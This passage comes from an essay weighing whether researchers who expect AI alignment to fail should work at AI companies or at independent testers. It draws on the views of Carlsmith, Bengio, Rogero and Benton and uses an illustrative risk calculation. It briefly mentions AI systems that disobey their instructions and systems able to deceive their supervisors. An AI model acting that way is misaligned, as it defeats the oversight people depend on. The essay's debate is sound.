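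If Ellen is right about complexity and competition, *r* may be close to zero, but that would make the work useless rather than harmful. The argument that the work does harm depends on it improving sales and image. Better sales can raise the risk directly by speeding up development, so *r* should be the benefit minus any such harm. A better image can make a halt less likely, which increases *d*.

An obvious objection is that this argument implies AI companies should do less safety work, and that a company could make the world safer by closing its safety team. Ellen accepts something close to this. In the discussion after the essay, Ellen would rather see "less talented sketchy-looking people" take the jobs, and wants organisations that care about AI safety to stop recommending those jobs. This is consistent, but only if a safety team's effect on the company's image matters more than its work.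 A company with a weaker team would probably fix fewer faults. Voters and officials also probably could not tell a weak safety team from a strong one, in which case the company would lose much of the safety benefit while still looking almost as respectable.

80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, told Ellen that it disagreed and that a job at an AI company, even one outside safety, can be the best step for some of its readers. Another participant argued that if a worried researcher turns the job down, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the company will still get nearly all the benefit to its image.

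The replacement argument is sound for one person, but it implies that joining does less good as well as less harm. If the replacement would achieve four-fifths as much, the worried researcher adds only the remaining fifth. Ellen answers that people should consider what would happen if a whole community refused. A coordinated refusal could deprive the companies of talent and get politicians' attention, though the companies' models would also lose more safety work than if one person refused.

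Joe Rogero of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, gives engineers the same advice in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025). He thinks no major AI company could be relied on to notice that its safety efforts were failing and then stop. He credits Anthropic and DeepMind with landmark research but considers it too little, too late. He also doubts that a new employee could steer a company against its financial interests.

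Rogero is sceptical about joining an AI company in order to raise the alarm later. Companies show their most sensitive information to senior staff, a whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and outsiders may not recognise the evidence as alarming. Coxon's resignation is partial evidence against this view, because he had little seniority and reached a very large audience without needing to reveal a secret. But he can't resign from Anthropic again, and later resignations may get less attention.

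Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, made a more recent appeal in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough, because they sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He has an interest in persuading people to leave, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safe AI and needs staff.

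Bengio and Rogero object more to working for AI companies than to safety work itself. LawZero does technical safety research, and Rogero recommends several outside organisations that also do it. An alignment pessimist who accepts their objection can refuse a job at an AI company and still do safety work.

### The case for taking part

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes an unusually candid case for joining an AI developer. In late 2025 he left Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, to help Anthropic decide what character and values Claude should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he gives AI at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future. He says that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, that nobody in a wiser world would let any company try, and that Anthropic itself could play an important part in human extinction.

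He joined anyway because he thought the job might be the best way for him to help. AI companies can do alignment research on the most advanced models, share evidence of danger and support regulation, and he thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things. He also wanted to see how AI development works after years of writing about it from outside. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure than he would like. He does not think his choice depends on this, because a person can do good within an organisation that does harm overall.

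Carlsmith accepts that the choice has several costs.

| Cost | His response |
|---|---|
| People may take his job as an endorsement of Anthropic | He published his disagreements with the company |
| Anthropic already employs a large share of the field's talent | He accepts that he is adding to the problem |
| The company may limit what he says | He agreed in advance that it must approve only writing about his work there |
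| Colleagues, salary and shares may bias him | He will keep talking to outsiders and make sure he can afford to leave |
| Much of the danger comes from AI that disobeys its instructions, however good they are | He expects the instructions to matter in other ways |

He supports a worldwide halt to superintelligence until people understand much better how to build it safely, but he doesn't think everyone should work only on achieving a halt. Many versions of a halt would only delay superintelligence, and somebody has to use that time to make AI safe. By the arithmetic above, this is a good reply to critics who treat a halt as a complete solution, because safety work is worth more when a halt is temporary or leaves some risk.

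The weaker part of his case concerns *d*. He argues that a company can promote restraint by publishing evidence of danger or supporting the right laws, which would make a halt more likely. Yet he is wary of relying on Anthropic to do such things when they would cost it a lot of money, as a halt would. His argument therefore works better for help that costs the company little than for the moment when it might have to give up its most valuable product.

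One reader asked why Carlsmith was comfortable accepting equity when his job might require him to conclude that further training was unsafe. An Anthropic employee who holds shares replied that they had never noticed the money affecting their advice, and that friends and colleagues distort people's judgement far more. Another reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. Both replies have some merit. If colleagues are the larger influence, refusing shares would remove only part of the bias, and working somewhere else might remove more.

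A person could accept all of Carlsmith's calculations and still refuse the work, because the inequality can't settle whether the work is permissible. Carlsmith treats that as a separate question from whether a job does good, and believes that some safety researchers at AI companies pass both tests. On Krieger's account of complicity, described earlier, someone who thinks that building frontier AI is wrong would keep some responsibility for it even if their work lowered the risk.

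### Conditions for taking part

Between refusing every job and accepting any job that seems useful, an alignment pessimist can take part on conditions. The public-health record suggests five.

A researcher who expects alignment to fail can say plainly what the work does not fix. A volunteer at a needle exchange can tell a client that a clean syringe won't prevent an overdose, whereas the word "light" on a cigarette pack gave smokers a false impression of safety. A researcher whose training method reduces misconduct in tests could write in the summary, which is what most people read, that nobody has tried the method on a system able to deceive its supervisors. This limits legitimation and so keeps *d* down. It works only if the researcher has the final say over the wording, which is worth settling before accepting the job.

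A safety researcher should be as independent of the supplier as possible. The tobacco research council exerted its influence by choosing which projects to fund, so the researcher should find out who makes that choice and who can block a paper. The researcher's own financial stake matters too. Coxon told Axios that he left two months before his Anthropic shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value, though he still held shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. Pledging shares to charity helps less than it seems, because the donor still wants the charity to receive more.

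It is better to measure outcomes than proxies where possible. Nobody can count the catastrophes a method has prevented, so the nearest substitutes are failures in real use and results from tests that outsiders designed. Before starting, the researcher can write down what result would show that the method had failed. Otherwise, it is easy to keep finding new measures on which the work looks successful, and so to overestimate *r*.

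Safety researchers can call for binding rules or a verified halt while they work on current models. The British government similarly planned to give smokers free vapes while it taxed cigarettes and prepared a ban on selling them to the next generation. Public support for a halt offsets *d* directly. If a team's work lowers the chance of a halt by half a percentage point and its members' public support raises it by the same amount, the net loss is zero. Anthropic's staff endorsed Coxon's warning without resigning, which shows that this kind of support is possible. But an employee who campaigns for a halt only in private does not correct the impression that the job gives outsiders.

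Someone who expects alignment to fail but takes a safety job anyway should decide in advance what would make them stop. Bengio says that for years he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. A rule written before the job brings a salary and friendships is harder to argue away. The rule should not depend on a promise that the employer can withdraw. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic has removed its pledge to halt development if it cannot control the risks. Anyone who had planned to leave if the company broke that pledge would now need another rule.

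A useful rule refers to events the researcher can recognise. They might resolve to leave if the company hides a serious incident, forbids them to publish an unfavourable result, or lobbies against a halt that its rivals have agreed to join. They could also set a date by which the work must have produced something outsiders can use. Carlsmith has a partial version of such a rule, since he says being unable to do the public writing he wants would be a strong reason to leave.

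### Choosing between a company and an outside institute

Joe Benton faced this choice in 2026, when he left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he says that AI could permanently disempower humanity within a few years. He thinks holding back progress is technically possible, but that governments won't find the political will while outsiders can't see what AI companies are building. He wants to show that independent checks can work.

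Consider a researcher in a similar position who expects alignment to fail. One person's effect is too small to show clearly, so suppose that 100 such researchers make the same choice. All the numbers in this example are invented. A halt is 10% likely without these researchers, and a catastrophe is 50% likely if there is no halt. They would cut the risk by 2% at the company, where they would have better access to models and computing, and by 1% at the institute.

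| Choice | Chance of a halt | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Neither job | 10% | 45.00% |
| Company, if the work makes a halt less likely | 9% | 44.59% |
| Company, if it has no effect on a halt | 10% | 44.10% |
| Institute, if the work has no effect on a halt | 10% | 44.55% |
| Institute, if it makes a halt more likely | 11% | 44.06% |

Both jobs are better than doing neither in every row. If neither affects the chance of a halt, the researchers should join the company, because they would achieve more there. The institute is the better choice if a halt would be at least 0.9 percentage points more likely with them there than at the company. Benton's reasons for moving are mostly about this difference. Independent testers can tell governments how dangerous the models are, and their methods could help inspectors enforce a halt later.

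The researcher should also ask who would otherwise fill each post. A rich company can probably replace a safety researcher more easily than a small institute can, which favours the institute. But some experiments need tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, and a researcher may only be able to run them at a rich company.

The institute may not be independent. If it needs a company's permission to examine an unreleased model, it has a reason to avoid offending the company. Benton wants the public to demand that companies submit to independent assessments and report serious incidents and near misses. Until the law requires this, a researcher should ask the institute whether it can publish a damaging report without the company's consent, and whether it would keep its access afterwards.

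With these numbers, an alignment pessimist who has both offers and thinks a halt is possible should probably choose the institute, unless the research can be done only at a company. In that case, the company job is still defensible, but before starting, the researcher should get a written guarantee of the right to publish and to speak about the risks.
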